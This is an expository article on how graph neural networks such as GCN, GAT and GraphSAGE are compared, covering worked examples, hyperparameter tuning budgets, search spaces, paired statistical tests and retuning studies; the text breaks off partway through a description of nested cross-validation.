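# Tuned simple baselines and the evidence for progress in graph neural networks

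## Graph neural networks and how they are compared

In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each linking two nodes. Many kinds of data have this form, such as papers linked by citations, atoms linked by chemical bonds, and people linked by friendships. A graph neural network takes a graph as input and learns to predict something about its nodes, its edges or the graph as a whole. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proposed many designs, or architectures, for these networks. A paper that introduces one usually includes a table in which the new design scores higher than a set of baselines, meaning existing or simpler methods. From 2018 on, other researchers reran many of these comparisons with equal care for every model, and the advantage of the newer design often shrank or vanished. The conclusions a rerun can support depend on what the networks compute and how researchers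 produce the tables.

### Graph datasets and their tasks

A typical graph dataset holds the edges, a list of numbers for each node (its feature vector), and the labels that a model has to predict. Cora, one of the oldest test cases, is a network of 2,708 scientific papers and 5,429 citation links. Each paper's feature vector has 1,433 entries that record which words occur in it, and each paper belongs to one of seven subject classes. In the usual set-up, the model receives all the features and links, plus the classes of 140 papers (twenty per subject), and has to predict the classes of the rest, a task called node classification.

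In graph classification, the dataset contains many graphs, and the model predicts a class for each. In the MUTAG dataset, each graph is a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and the model predicts whether the molecule causes genetic mutations. The model combines the vectors of all the atoms into one, for example by averaging them, and classifies the result. Predicting a quantity instead of a class is called graph regression.

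Link prediction is the task of finding missing edges in a graph. *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a knowledge base recording that the dancer Mikhail Baryshnikov studied at the Vaganova Academy. A model should infer from this that he lived in Russia, even if nobody has entered that fact. The paper's main test for this task, FB15k-237, comes from the database Freebase and has 14,541 entities and 237 kinds of relation. The model learns from 272,115 known facts and has to recover 20,466 hidden ones.

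### One GCN step by hand

The most common neural baseline in this field is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced for node classification. It is a message-passing network: in every layer, each node's vector is replaced by a combination of its own vector and those of its neighbours. For a node $v$ the update is

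$$h_v^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\; h_u^{(l-1)} W^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $l$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $d_v$ is the number of its neighbours plus one. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of trained weights shared by all nodes. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The fraction limits how much the sum grows with the number of neighbours, and it makes neighbours with many links of their own count for less.

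Take three nodes in a row, A–B–C, so that $d$ is 2 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. Let the starting vectors be (1, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 0), and let $W$ have the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), which means that it turns a pair (x, y) into (x + y, y − x). For B, the neighbours A and C each get the weight 1/√(2·3) ≈ 0.41, and B's own vector gets 1/√(3·3) ≈ 0.33. The weighted sum is 0.41·(1, 0) + 0.33·(0, 3) + 0.41·(2, 0) ≈ (1.22, 1.00). Multiplying by $W$ gives (2.22, −0.22), and ReLU sets the negative entry to zero. The same arithmetic for all three nodes gives:

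| Node | Start | Weighted sum | Times W | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.50, 1.22) | (1.72, 0.72) | (1.72, 0.72) |
| B | (0, 3) | (1.22, 1.00) | (2.22, −0.22) | (2.22, 0) |
| C | (2, 0) | (1.00, 1.22) | (2.22, 0.22) | (2.22, 0.22) |

If node A is linked to B and B to C, but A is not linked to C, then A's vector depends on B after one layer. After two layers it also depends on C, by way of B, so the number of layers sets how far information can travel. In the last layer the vector has one entry per class, and a softmax function turns the entries into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights so that the labelled nodes get a high probability for their true class. Kipf and Welling used two layers, with 16 numbers per node between them.

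Removing the neighbours from the sum leaves an ordinary multilayer perceptron (MLP) that uses only each node's own features. The score of this graph-free baseline gives some idea of how much the edges contribute. In Kipf and Welling's tests on Cora, the MLP classified 55.1% of the test papers correctly, against 81.5% for GCN.

### What later designs changed

*Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced GraphSAGE, which randomly samples each node's neighbours (25 in one layer and 10 in the other in the paper's experiments) and summarises their vectors, for instance by taking the mean. It then concatenates the summary with the node's own previous vector. GraphSAGE can also process nodes that were absent during training.

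The graph attention network (GAT) replaces GCN's fixed fraction with learned weights. In *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017), a small trainable function scores each neighbour from the two nodes' vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Two other early message-passing networks, GIN and GatedGCN, often appear alongside these. GIN sums the neighbours' vectors and passes the total through a small MLP, while GatedGCN has a learned gate on every edge. GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT, GIN and GatedGCN are the core of the classic networks.

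RGCN, the relational version of GCN that Schlichtkrull and colleagues proposed, is meant for heterogeneous graphs, those with several types of node or edge. It has a separate weight matrix $W_r$ for each relation type $r$:

$$h_v^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(h_v^{(l-1)} W_0^{(l)} + \sum_{r} \frac{1}{|N_r(v)|} \sum_{u \in N_r(v)} h_u^{(l-1)} W_r^{(l)}\Big)$$

$N_r(v)$ is the set of nodes linked to node $v$ by relation $r$, and $|N_r(v)|$ is its size, so the model averages the neighbours separately for each relation. (Schlichtkrull and colleagues also allow other normalising constants.) $W_0$ applies to the node's own vector. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks* (Thanapalasingam, van Berkel and colleagues, 2021) explains that the model also adds a reverse edge for every edge, so that information can flow both ways. The number of matrices is therefore twice the number of relations plus one, or 475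 for the 237 relations of FB15k-237. With vectors of length 100, a GCN layer has 10,000 weights and an unrestricted RGCN layer has 4.75 million. To reduce this number, Schlichtkrull and colleagues built the matrices from a small shared set, whose size must also be chosen before training.

Graph transformers take their attention mechanism from the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Attention lets any two nodes exchange information within a single layer, whether or not an edge joins them. Many graph transformers also contain message-passing layers, as Luo, Shi and Wu (2024) point out in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, so they overlap with message-passing networks.

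The case for the newer designs rested largely on four weaknesses of message passing. One is over-smoothing: with many layers, the nodes' vectors become too similar to tell the classes apart. The worked example shows a mild form, with the distance between B and C falling from 3.6 to 0.22 after one layer. Another is over-squashing. If every node has ten neighbours, three layers feed about a thousand paths into a single vector of fixed length, and much of the information may be lost. A third is distance. Two nodes six steps apart need at least six layers to influence one another, and added layers make both smoothing and squashing worse. A graph transformer can connect such nodes directly.

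The last weakness concerns homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. Papers mostly cite others on the same subject, for example, so averaging over neighbours strengthens the signal. Where linked nodes tend to differ in class (heterophily), the same averaging seems bound to mix up the classes, and several later networks include components designed to prevent this.

These beliefs are reasonable, but Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, collected simple counterexamples to their general versions. In one, every edge joins nodes of different classes and all nodes have identical features, yet a single layer that sums over neighbours classifies every node correctly because the classes differ in their number of neighbours. They also argue that when accuracy falls with depth, the cause may be vanishing gradients or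 overfitting rather than smoothing. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect an advantage on some datasets, but doesn't establish which ones or how large the advantage is. Researchers turned to result tables to find out, but these have not shown a clear winner so far. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, found that neither message-passing networks nor graph transformers lead on a majority of datasets.

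### How a comparison table comes about

To compare a new network with GCN on Cora, a researcher first splits the nodes into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set and a test set. Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2016), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings*, drew 20 papers per class at random for training and 1,000 for testing. Kipf and Welling kept that split and added 500 other papers for validation, and Veličković and colleagues did the same. The choice of split affects measured accuracy. Kipf and Welling's GCN scored 81.5% on this fixed split of Cora but averaged 80.1% over ten random splits of the same size. On Citeseer, another citation network, the two figures were 70.3% and 67.9%.

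Training also involves chance, because the weights start from random values and dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting, switches off a random part of the network at each step. A number called the seed fixes these random choices for one run. Careful researchers train with several seeds and report the mean score with a measure of spread; Veličković and colleagues did 100 runs on Cora, Luo and colleagues five per model. The figure after the ± sign is not always the same measure. For GAT on Cora, 83.0 ± 0.7, it is a standard deviation over runs on the fixed split. For GCN on random splits, 80.1 ± 0.5, it is a standard error over ten splits, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. GAT's lead over the published GCN score was 1.5 points. The spread across splits does not make this lead an accident, since both models had the same test papers, but a different draw of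 papers could easily have produced a different gap. Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, notes more generally that the spread over seeds on a fixed split leaves out variation from the choice of test nodes.

Hyperparameters are the settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate, the number of layers and the dropout rate. The search space is the set of values the researcher considers for them. Luo and colleagues allowed three learning rates, three vector lengths, four dropout rates, one to ten layers, two kinds of normalisation or none, and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) either on or off. A full grid has 2,160 combinations for each model on each dataset, before any repetition over seeds. Researchers often try only some of the combinations. The number they try for a model is its tuning budget, and unequal budgets alone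 can produce a performance gap between two models.

In validation selection, the researcher picks the settings with the best validation score and only then looks at their test score. Choosing by test score would favour settings that happened to suit those particular test nodes, so the reported score would be too high. Podstawski recommends using validation data for every choice, including when to stop training. Researchers can follow this rule and still tune on few datasets. Kipf and Welling, for example, tuned the dropout rate, regularisation strength and vector length on Cora alone and used the same values for Citeseer and Pubmed.

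Papers that propose a new model often copy their baseline results from earlier papers. On Cora, Yang and colleagues measured 68.0% accuracy for label propagation, an old method that spreads the known labels along the edges. Kipf and Welling copied that number, and Veličković and colleagues then copied it from Kipf and Welling, together with GCN's 81.5%. Both groups say that they reuse earlier results, but not every paper does. Podstawski compared a 2026 paper on a method that joins language models to graphs with an earlier paper, and found that all 32 baseline entries in one part of the 2026 paper's table were identical to the earlier paper's, with no statement that they came from there.

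There are decent reasons for copying baseline results. *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) notes that many older methods had no released code. Copying also saves computation and avoids the risk of running a rival's method badly. But a copied baseline keeps the tuning of the year it first appeared, while the new model benefits from what people have learned since. Veličković and colleagues partly guarded against this by rerunning GCN with 64 numbers per node, to match GAT's width, under two activation functions. It reached 81.4% on Cora, so width alone did not explain GAT's lead, though depth, dropout and normalisation might have.

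Rerunning the baselines does not help much if nobody tunes them. *Toward a universal foundation model for graph-structured data* (2026) runs four classic baselines with two layers, one learning rate and one dropout rate on all four datasets, using a single seed. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) runs some baselines at the default or recommended settings from their original papers, with the stated aim of a fair comparison. Practice varies this much partly because there is no common rule. *Position: Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks* (Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the lack of consistent evaluation protocols, and *GraphNetz* (2026) adds that headline differences are reported without confidence intervals or paired comparisons, which compare models on the same splits and seeds.

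### Three claims that need separating

A retuning study repeats the hyperparameter search for older models and compares their results with those of newer ones. When the gap narrows, readers tend to conflate three conclusions: the published baseline score was too low, the tuned baseline matches the new model, and the architecture makes no difference. Each conclusion needs stronger evidence than the one before.

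A published baseline score was too low if even one setting of the old model, chosen on validation data, scores clearly higher on the same split. For example, if GCN with better settings scores well above 81.5% on Cora's standard split, the old figure understates GCN's performance, regardless of how other models perform. The newer model may still be better, because its score might also rise with more tuning.

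Showing that two models perform equally well requires tuning both equally and measuring precisely enough to rule out any gap that would matter. As Podstawski writes, "A non-significant difference is not evidence of equivalence." Suppose two models have the same mean accuracy on Cora over five seeds each, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, as GAT had. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from about −1.0 to +1.0 points, so one model could still have a real advantage two thirds the size of GAT's original lead. With 100 seeds each, the interval shrinks to about ±0.2 points, but it still covers only one split.

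Ties on Cora cannot show that architecture makes no difference in general, because Cora may be too easy or too small to separate the models. The general claim also covers datasets on which theory predicts a difference, such as those with tasks that depend on distant nodes. A GCN with normalisation and residual connections in every layer is a good baseline, but it is not quite the same network as the 2016 GCN. If those additions closed the gap with newer models, then design did matter.

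Tests that change one component and hold the rest constant give more direct evidence on whether architecture matters. Veličković and colleagues compared GAT with a copy that gave every neighbour the same weight, using a set of protein-interaction graphs. GAT scored 0.973 and the copy 0.934 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with spreads of 0.002 and 0.006. The copy used GAT's settings, which may not have been the best for it, so part of the gap could come from tuning. If the gap remains after each version is tuned separately, that one dataset is enough to refute the claim that architecture never matters.

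## How unequal tuning produces an apparent gain

Suppose two graph neural networks are equally good. For both, the accuracy of a randomly chosen hyperparameter setting follows the same normal distribution, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 1 point. A single trial of either network scores 80% on average. But a researcher who tries several settings keeps the best one, and the expected best rises with the number of trials:

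| Settings tried | Expected best score, in points above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If the baseline gets 10 trials and the new network gets 100, the new network leads by about 1 point on average. It also wins 10 comparisons out of 11, because each of the 110 trials is equally likely to be the best and 100 of them belong to the new network. If the researcher runs the baseline only once, at a default setting no better than a random one, the expected lead is 2.5 points. For comparison, GAT's published lead over GCN on Cora was 1.5 points.

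The first trials gain the most. Going from one setting to ten gains 1.5 points, and going from ten to a hundred gains only one more, so even a modest search can recover much of what an untuned baseline has lost. Real accuracies also have a ceiling, which the normal curve does not include. *Diffusing to the Top* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports results for GCN on Cora tuned with a full grid, a random search over a fifth of it, and a search over a tenth. Test accuracy was 82.0%, 81.5% and 81.9%. The paper also reports that on some datasets, more than 20 times the tuning time improved GCN by less than 1 point. These small differences still changed the order of two models. APPNP, a relative of GCN that spreads its predictions further along the edges, was ahead of GCN after the random search (81.7% against 81.5%) and behind it after the full grid (81.9% against 82.0%).

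### Better settings and better luck

Some of the gain from a long search is real, because a better learning rate gives a network that will also do better on new data. The rest is luck, from a favourable seed or from settings that happen to suit the particular nodes on which the researcher scores them.

Suppose that in the example the true quality of a setting varies with a standard deviation of 0.8 points and luck adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which together give the spread of 1 point. The best of 100 observed scores still lies 2.5 points above the mean. On average, 1.6 of those points come from quality, which accounts for 64% of the total variance, and the other 0.9 come from luck. If the researcher retrains the chosen setting with new seeds and scores it on fresh nodes, the expected result is 81.6%, not 82.5%.

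Selecting results by test accuracy inflates the reported number because it favors runs that were lucky on the test set, a bias that selecting on validation data avoids. The Cora figures above include a mild case, since Lin and colleagues trained each chosen setting in two ways and reported the higher test accuracy. Reporting the best seed has the same effect. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points over seeds, as GAT had on Cora, the best of ten seeds lies about 1.1 points above the average run.

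Validation selection does not correct for unequal tuning budgets, however. The chosen network's 1.6 points are real, but the rival in this example has equally good settings that nobody looked for. A researcher can therefore keep the test set untouched, report honest averages over seeds and still publish a lead that comes from tuning alone. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues modelled the whole benchmarking process and found that data sampling, initial weights and hyperparameter choice all had a marked effect on results. They argue that a sound comparison should vary all three, but this takes so much computation that researchers cut corners.

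### Performance as a function of the budget

One remedy is to report a curve in place of a single best score. Card, Schwartz and colleagues proposed this in *Show Your Work* (2019), a study of experiments in natural language processing. After a random search, a researcher already has a validation score for every trial, and those scores are enough to estimate the expected best of any smaller number $n$ of trials:

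$$\hat{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\Big(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\Big)$$

$v$ runs over the observed scores and $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ is the share of trials that scored $v$ or less. The bracket is the probability that the best of $n$ draws is exactly $v$. For five trials with scores of 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, the formula gives their mean, 80, when $n = 1$. When $n = 3$, the five brackets are 0.008, 0.056, 0.152, 0.296 and 0.488, and the expected best is 81.2.

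With $n = 5$ it gives 81.6, although the best of these five trials scored 82, because the formula in effect draws with replacement and can pick the same trial twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues, in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), showed that the estimator is biased and tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased one. For $n = 3$ in the example, the unbiased estimator averages the best score over all ten sets of three different trials, which gives 81.5 instead of 81.2. The original team, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They compared three estimators by how often each picked the wrong model as the better one, and the two biased estimators made the fewest mistakes. Low variance apparently matters at least as much as being unbiased when ranking two models.

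The ranking of two models can change with the number of tuning trials, even when both get the same number. Card and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional network on a five-class sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about ten trials, and the convolutional network did after that. The best validation scores after 50 trials were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the convolutional network. A paper that gave both models five trials would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that gave both fifty.

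Card and colleagues also used the curves to estimate how much tuning had gone into published scores. An earlier paper had introduced a dataset of science questions, SciTail, and reported that its new model, DGEM, beat three others. To match the published scores in expectation, the simplest baseline needed 2 trials and DGEM needed 20, which suggests that the baselines had received too little tuning. With a large budget, every model improved substantially on its published score, and the leading model changed with the budget. This inference depends on the search space, though, which Card and colleagues had to choose themselves because the earlier paper had not described its own.

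Readers seldom have the information to draw such a curve. In a random sample of fifty papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% stated the number of trials and only 8% gave the bounds of the search. The method also assumes random search, so it does not apply when a researcher adjusts settings by hand, and it cannot extend a curve beyond the number of trials run.

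### How the search space can reverse a ranking

Giving each model the same number of tuning trials does not make a comparison fair if one model's good settings lie outside the range searched. Cooper, Lu and colleagues demonstrate this in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) with VGG16, an image classifier, trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. They first repeated an earlier comparison of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights. They tuned the learning rate for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), SGD with momentum, and Adam, which scales each weight's step separately. With its other settings left at their defaults, Adam did worse than the other two. When they also tuned ε, a small constant in Adam's formula, all three performed about equally well.

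Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus ε. When ε is very large, the estimate hardly matters, and Adam behaves almost like SGD with momentum. Cooper and colleagues found the best results at the high end of the range and settled on values of ε between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², so the wider search space nearly contained the rival method. Something similar can happen with graph transformers. If a model has both attention and message-passing layers, a perfect search is guaranteed to rank it at least as high as the message-passing network inside it only if the search can switch attention off.

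Statistical significance gives no protection here. Repeating runs with new seeds measures the variation among networks from one search space, and says nothing about the scores that another space would have produced. Cooper and colleagues therefore define the problem in terms of what a researcher could conclude. Let $p$ be a claim such as "SGD outperforms Adam", let $\mathcal{B}p$ mean that the procedure leads one to conclude $p$, and let $\Diamond_t$ mean that some choice of search settings can reliably bring this about within expected computing time $t$. A trustworthy procedure satisfies

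$$\neg\,(\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}p \wedge \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg p)$$

The condition is that nobody with time $t$ can steer the procedure to conclude both $p$ and not $p$. One procedure that meets it is a random search that divides its trials into groups and draws a conclusion only if every group supports it. The proof assumes a limit on how much the permitted search distributions differ from one another.

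They relaxed the rule for their experiment. They ran 200 random trials per optimizer, drew small subsamples 10,000 times and counted how often they reached each conclusion. SGD failed to beat Adam in 79% of the draws, so a researcher who requires 75% agreement would conclude that SGD does not outperform Adam, and one who requires 80% would conclude nothing. The procedure guards only against contradictory conclusions, so two researchers who search the same poor range will agree but may both be wrong.

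### Three meanings of a fair budget

"Equal tuning" can mean an equal number of trials, equal computing time or the same search space, and the three often disagree.

Giving every model the same number of tuning trials is the easiest rule to state, but it can favour one model because search spaces differ in their share of good settings. Suppose that 5% of the settings in GCN's space are near the best it can do, but only 0.5% of those in the space of a newer network with more hyperparameters. Sixty random trials then find at least one such setting 95% of the time for GCN and 26% of the time for the newer network. Card and colleagues add that experience narrows the ranges people search for a familiar model, and that there may be no way to measure how much. This favours older networks in a rerun. The bias probably runs the other way in the paper that introduced the newer network, since its inventors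 adjusted it throughout development and few of those trials are counted.

Equal computing time suits a practitioner who has a fixed number of hours, and it can change the comparison drastically. In the sentiment experiment, one run of logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, while one run of the convolutional network took 39 seconds on a graphics card. Fifty trials of logistic regression therefore took about as long as two of the network. But running time also depends on how well the code is written, so a slow implementation can make a good architecture look bad.

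Models can have the same search space only for the hyperparameters they share, and a shared range may still suit one model better than another. When Adam's ε was left at its default, the comparison of the three optimizers was misleading even though all three had the same grid of learning rates.

A claim about architecture is probably best tested by comparing models once every model's budget curve has flattened, in a search space wide enough that the best setting is not at its edge. When that takes too much compute, it matters which model had the larger budget. Card and colleagues point out that if a model with a small budget beats one with a large budget, more tuning of the winner cannot overturn the result. If the model with the large budget wins, the cause may be the model, the budget or both. This second case is the usual one when a new architecture beats copied baselines. It also arises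 when a retuning study gives GCN two thousand trials, takes the newer model's score from its original paper, and finds that GCN wins. That win shows only that the published baseline was too low.

### What a thousand test nodes can resolve

Even perfectly equal tuning leaves the question of how small a gap a test set can detect. GCN classified 81.5% of Cora's 1,000 test papers correctly. If those papers were an independent random sample from a larger population, the standard error would be

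$$\sqrt{\frac{0.815 \times 0.185}{1000}} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 79.1% to 83.9%. More seeds do not narrow it, because they only average out the chance in training. Ten times as many test nodes would reduce the standard error to 0.4 points. *Position* makes the general complaint that the field's small datasets often give high-variance results with limited statistical significance.

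However, nodes in a graph are not independent. *Testing for Network and Spatial Autocorrelation* (2017) explains that observations from nearby nodes in a network tend to be positively correlated, and that the correlation weakens as the number of edges between them grows. On Cora, two papers that cite each other tend to share a subject and vocabulary, and a message-passing network also computes their vectors from overlapping neighbourhoods, so if it misclassifies one, it is more likely to misclassify the other. Suppose the 1,000 test papers formed 200 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between errors within a group. The variance of the accuracy would then be three times as large and the standard error 2.1 points, as if there were only 333 independent papers.

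*Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference* (2019) proposes a permutation test for such dependence. The test measures how similar the values at linked nodes are, shuffles the values among the nodes while keeping the edges fixed, and compares the original similarity with the similarity after shuffling. A much higher original similarity in a model's errors suggests that the usual standard error is too small.

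New random splits help show how far a result depends on the choice of nodes, but they aren't independent samples. Two random test sets of 1,000 papers from Cora's 2,708 share about 370. Runs with different seeds on the same split are even less independent, so *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) averages over seeds before examining the spread over splits. On two datasets, differences near zero changed sign from one split to another.

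### Comparing models on the same nodes

The uncertainty of the difference between two models' scores can be much smaller than that of either score if both models are tested on the same nodes. Some nodes are hard for every model and some are easy for all of them. These nodes don't help show which model is better, and a paired comparison ignores them.

GAT scores 83.0% and GCN 81.5%, a lead of 1.5 points. If the two scores came from separate samples of 1,000 papers, the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 points, which is larger than the lead. If both networks were tested on the same 1,000 papers, and there were 61 that only one of them classified correctly, 38 by GAT and 23 by GCN, the standard error would be 0.8 points. McNemar's test gives the probability that fair coin tosses would split those 61 papers at least this unevenly, which is about 7%. If there were 41 such papers, split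 28 to 13, the lead would still be 1.5 points, but the probability would be about 3%. Published tables do not give these counts, so a reader cannot tell which case applies.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, a 2026 paper on software engineering agents, works out the best case. If all $m$ disagreements favour one model, the test gives $p = 2 \times (1/2)^m$, which first falls below 0.05 at $m = 6$. On $n$ test items, therefore, no accuracy gap below $6/n$ can be significant. For 1,000 nodes that is 0.6 points, and it rises as soon as some disagreements go the other way. Detecting a gap reliably takes more. *PolyRoute* (2026), which introduces a language benchmark, gives an approximate formula for the smallest difference that a paired test finds 80% of the time at a significance level of 0.01: $3.42\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the share of items on which the two systems differ. For graph datasets with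 1,000 and 10,000 test nodes it gives:

| Share of nodes on which the models differ | 1,000 test nodes | 10,000 test nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 6% | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 12% | 3.7 points | 1.2 points |

These figures assume independent nodes, so they are probably too optimistic for a citation network. Many leads on Cora are about the size of the smallest entry in the left column or smaller.

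### Ranks across ten tasks

Small leads on many datasets can together be better evidence for a new architecture than a lead on any one of them. Accuracies from different tasks can't sensibly be averaged, but the models can be ranked on each task and their ranks averaged. Da Costa and Modenesi took this approach in *GraphNetz*, a benchmarking framework that produces confidence intervals and significance tests by default. They trained GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and a graph transformer with ten seeds on one dataset from each of ten fields, including citation analysis, road networks and molecules, and ranked the models from 1 (best) to 4 on each task.

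GraphSAGE came out best, with a mean rank of 2.10. GCN averaged 2.40, the graph transformer 2.60 and GAT, in last place, 2.90, so the largest gap was 0.80. The Friedman test, which asks whether the mean ranks differ more than random ordering would make them, gave $p = 0.56$. The Nemenyi test compares individual pairs, and its threshold for $k$ models and $N$ tasks is

$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

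where $q$ is about 2.57 for four models at the 0.05 level. Four models and ten tasks give 1.48, so no model is significantly better than any other.

The data support a weaker claim than Da Costa and Modenesi's conclusion that differences between these architectures disappear at typical sample sizes. A gap of 0.80 in average rank would need about 35 tasks to reach statistical significance, so a test on ten tasks could easily have missed it. Ranks also ignore the size of the differences, some of which were very large. On a map of internet connections, GCN scored 0.967 and the graph transformer 0.598, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. On another task, GAT led by 0.02, but the ranking gives both wins the same weight.

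Within single datasets, the same framework did find differences. On Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed it compared every pair of models over ten seeds, with the Holm correction, which makes the criterion stricter as the number of tests grows. Ten of the 18 comparisons were significant. With ten seeds, the smallest $p$-value that the rank-based Wilcoxon test can give is 0.002, or 0.012 after correction for six comparisons. With five seeds, the smallest corrected value is 0.375, so even a model that won with every seed would not pass. These tests pair runs by seed on a fixed split, so they measure only whether a lead would survive retraining.

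In one of the significant results, GCN beat GAT on Cora by 1.8 points, the reverse of the order in GAT's original paper. Neither order necessarily reflects the architectures themselves. GraphNetz did no hyperparameter search. It gave all models vectors of length 64 and a fixed learning rate for each type of task, settings that may suit GCN better than GAT. It also scored each model after a fixed number of epochs (passes through the training data), without using validation data to decide when to stop. On a task of classifying images of handwritten digits, training lasted four epochs, and the four models in the ranking reached between 10% and 14% accuracy, while guessing gives about 10%. That task contributed a full set of ranks to the average, although none of the four models had learned much.

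## Studies that rerun every model under one protocol

Three studies older than *GraphNetz*, one each on nodes, whole graphs and links, also used one protocol for all models, but they tuned every model before comparing scores.

### Node classification on a hundred splits

By 2018, researchers had tested several new networks only on the fixed splits of Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, and had trained them in very different ways. GCN's original code stopped after at most 200 passes through the training data, GAT's after at most 100,000 and GraphSAGE's after 10. To remove these differences, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018), in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, used the same optimizer and stopping rule to train GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and MoNet, a generalisation of GCN with trainable filters.

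"Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation" used eight datasets, four of them new. Two of the new graphs link researchers who have written papers together, and two link Amazon products that customers often buy together. Each dataset was split at random 100 times, with 20 training and 30 validation nodes per class and all other nodes for testing. Every model was trained on each split from 20 sets of starting weights, for 2,000 runs per model and dataset. The hyperparameter search for GCN covered four hidden layer sizes, five learning rates, seven dropout rates and seven regularisation strengths, or 980 combinations. GAT has a second dropout rate, which raised its total to 6,860. A cap on the number of trained weights ruled out some of these combinations.

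GCN had the best average rank, 2.3 among ten methods. MoNet and GraphSAGE with mean aggregation each had 2.7, and GAT had 3.6. GCN was the most accurate on only two of the eight datasets, but it was never more than 0.9 points behind the best method. On Cora it trailed GAT by 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 in GAT's original paper.

On the Amazon Photo graph, 138 of GAT's 2,000 runs ended below 40% accuracy. These failed runs pulled its mean down to 85.7%, against 91.2% for GCN, although the medians were close. A researcher who saw such a low validation score would train the model again, so the mean probably understates how well GAT works in practice.

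Shchur and colleagues also compared four models on the usual split of the citation networks and on one other random split of the same size. Mean accuracies were:

| Model | Cora, usual | Cora, other | Citeseer, usual | Citeseer, other | Pubmed, usual | Pubmed, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.9 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 68.6 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| GAT | 82.8 | 77.9 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| MoNet | 82.2 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
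| GraphSAGE (max-pooling) | 77.4 | 74.5 | 67.0 | 63.1 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

GAT led on Cora and Citeseer with the usual split, and GCN led on both with the other split. On Pubmed, GCN led with the usual split and MoNet with the other, where every model scored 6 to 10 points lower. The gaps between the top three models on Cora and Citeseer are roughly the size of the standard error for 1,000 test nodes, so such reversals are not surprising.

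Later work links some of this variation to homophily. A test set can by chance contain many nodes whose neighbours belong to other classes, which changes how well a message-passing network does on it. In *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026) divided each of 15 datasets into four parts in three ways: at random, with the same class proportions in every part, and with both homophily and class balanced. They trained seven architectures with identical, untuned settings. On 8 of the 15 datasets, the best architecture depended on how they divided the nodes.

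Balancing homophily gave the most stable accuracies on 13 datasets. But in regressions, the homophily of the test set explained only 2% to 29% of the variation in accuracy between random splits. The datasets Texas and Cornell are also small, with 183 nodes each, so a test set has about 46 nodes and misclassifying one lowers accuracy by about 2 points.

*Graph Transductive Sharpening* (2026) still uses one fixed split for each of the four datasets that Shchur and colleagues introduced. Some leads hold on every split, though. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* reports that a transformer beat fixed features on all ten splits of the Minesweeper dataset, by 0.28 to 0.67 points.

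### Nested selection for whole graphs

In graph classification, some published scores came from the same data the researchers had used to choose their settings. In *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019) checked the papers and code for four networks. They found that GIN's paper had reported validation accuracy, and they could not tell whether DiffPool's scores came from validation or test data. None of the four networks came with the code for choosing settings.

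They reran these four networks and GraphSAGE on nine datasets, with a procedure that keeps the choice of settings inside each round of testing:

1. Divide the graphs into ten equal parts, or folds, with the same class proportions, and set one fold aside for testing.
2. Split the other nine folds into 90% training and 10% validation data.
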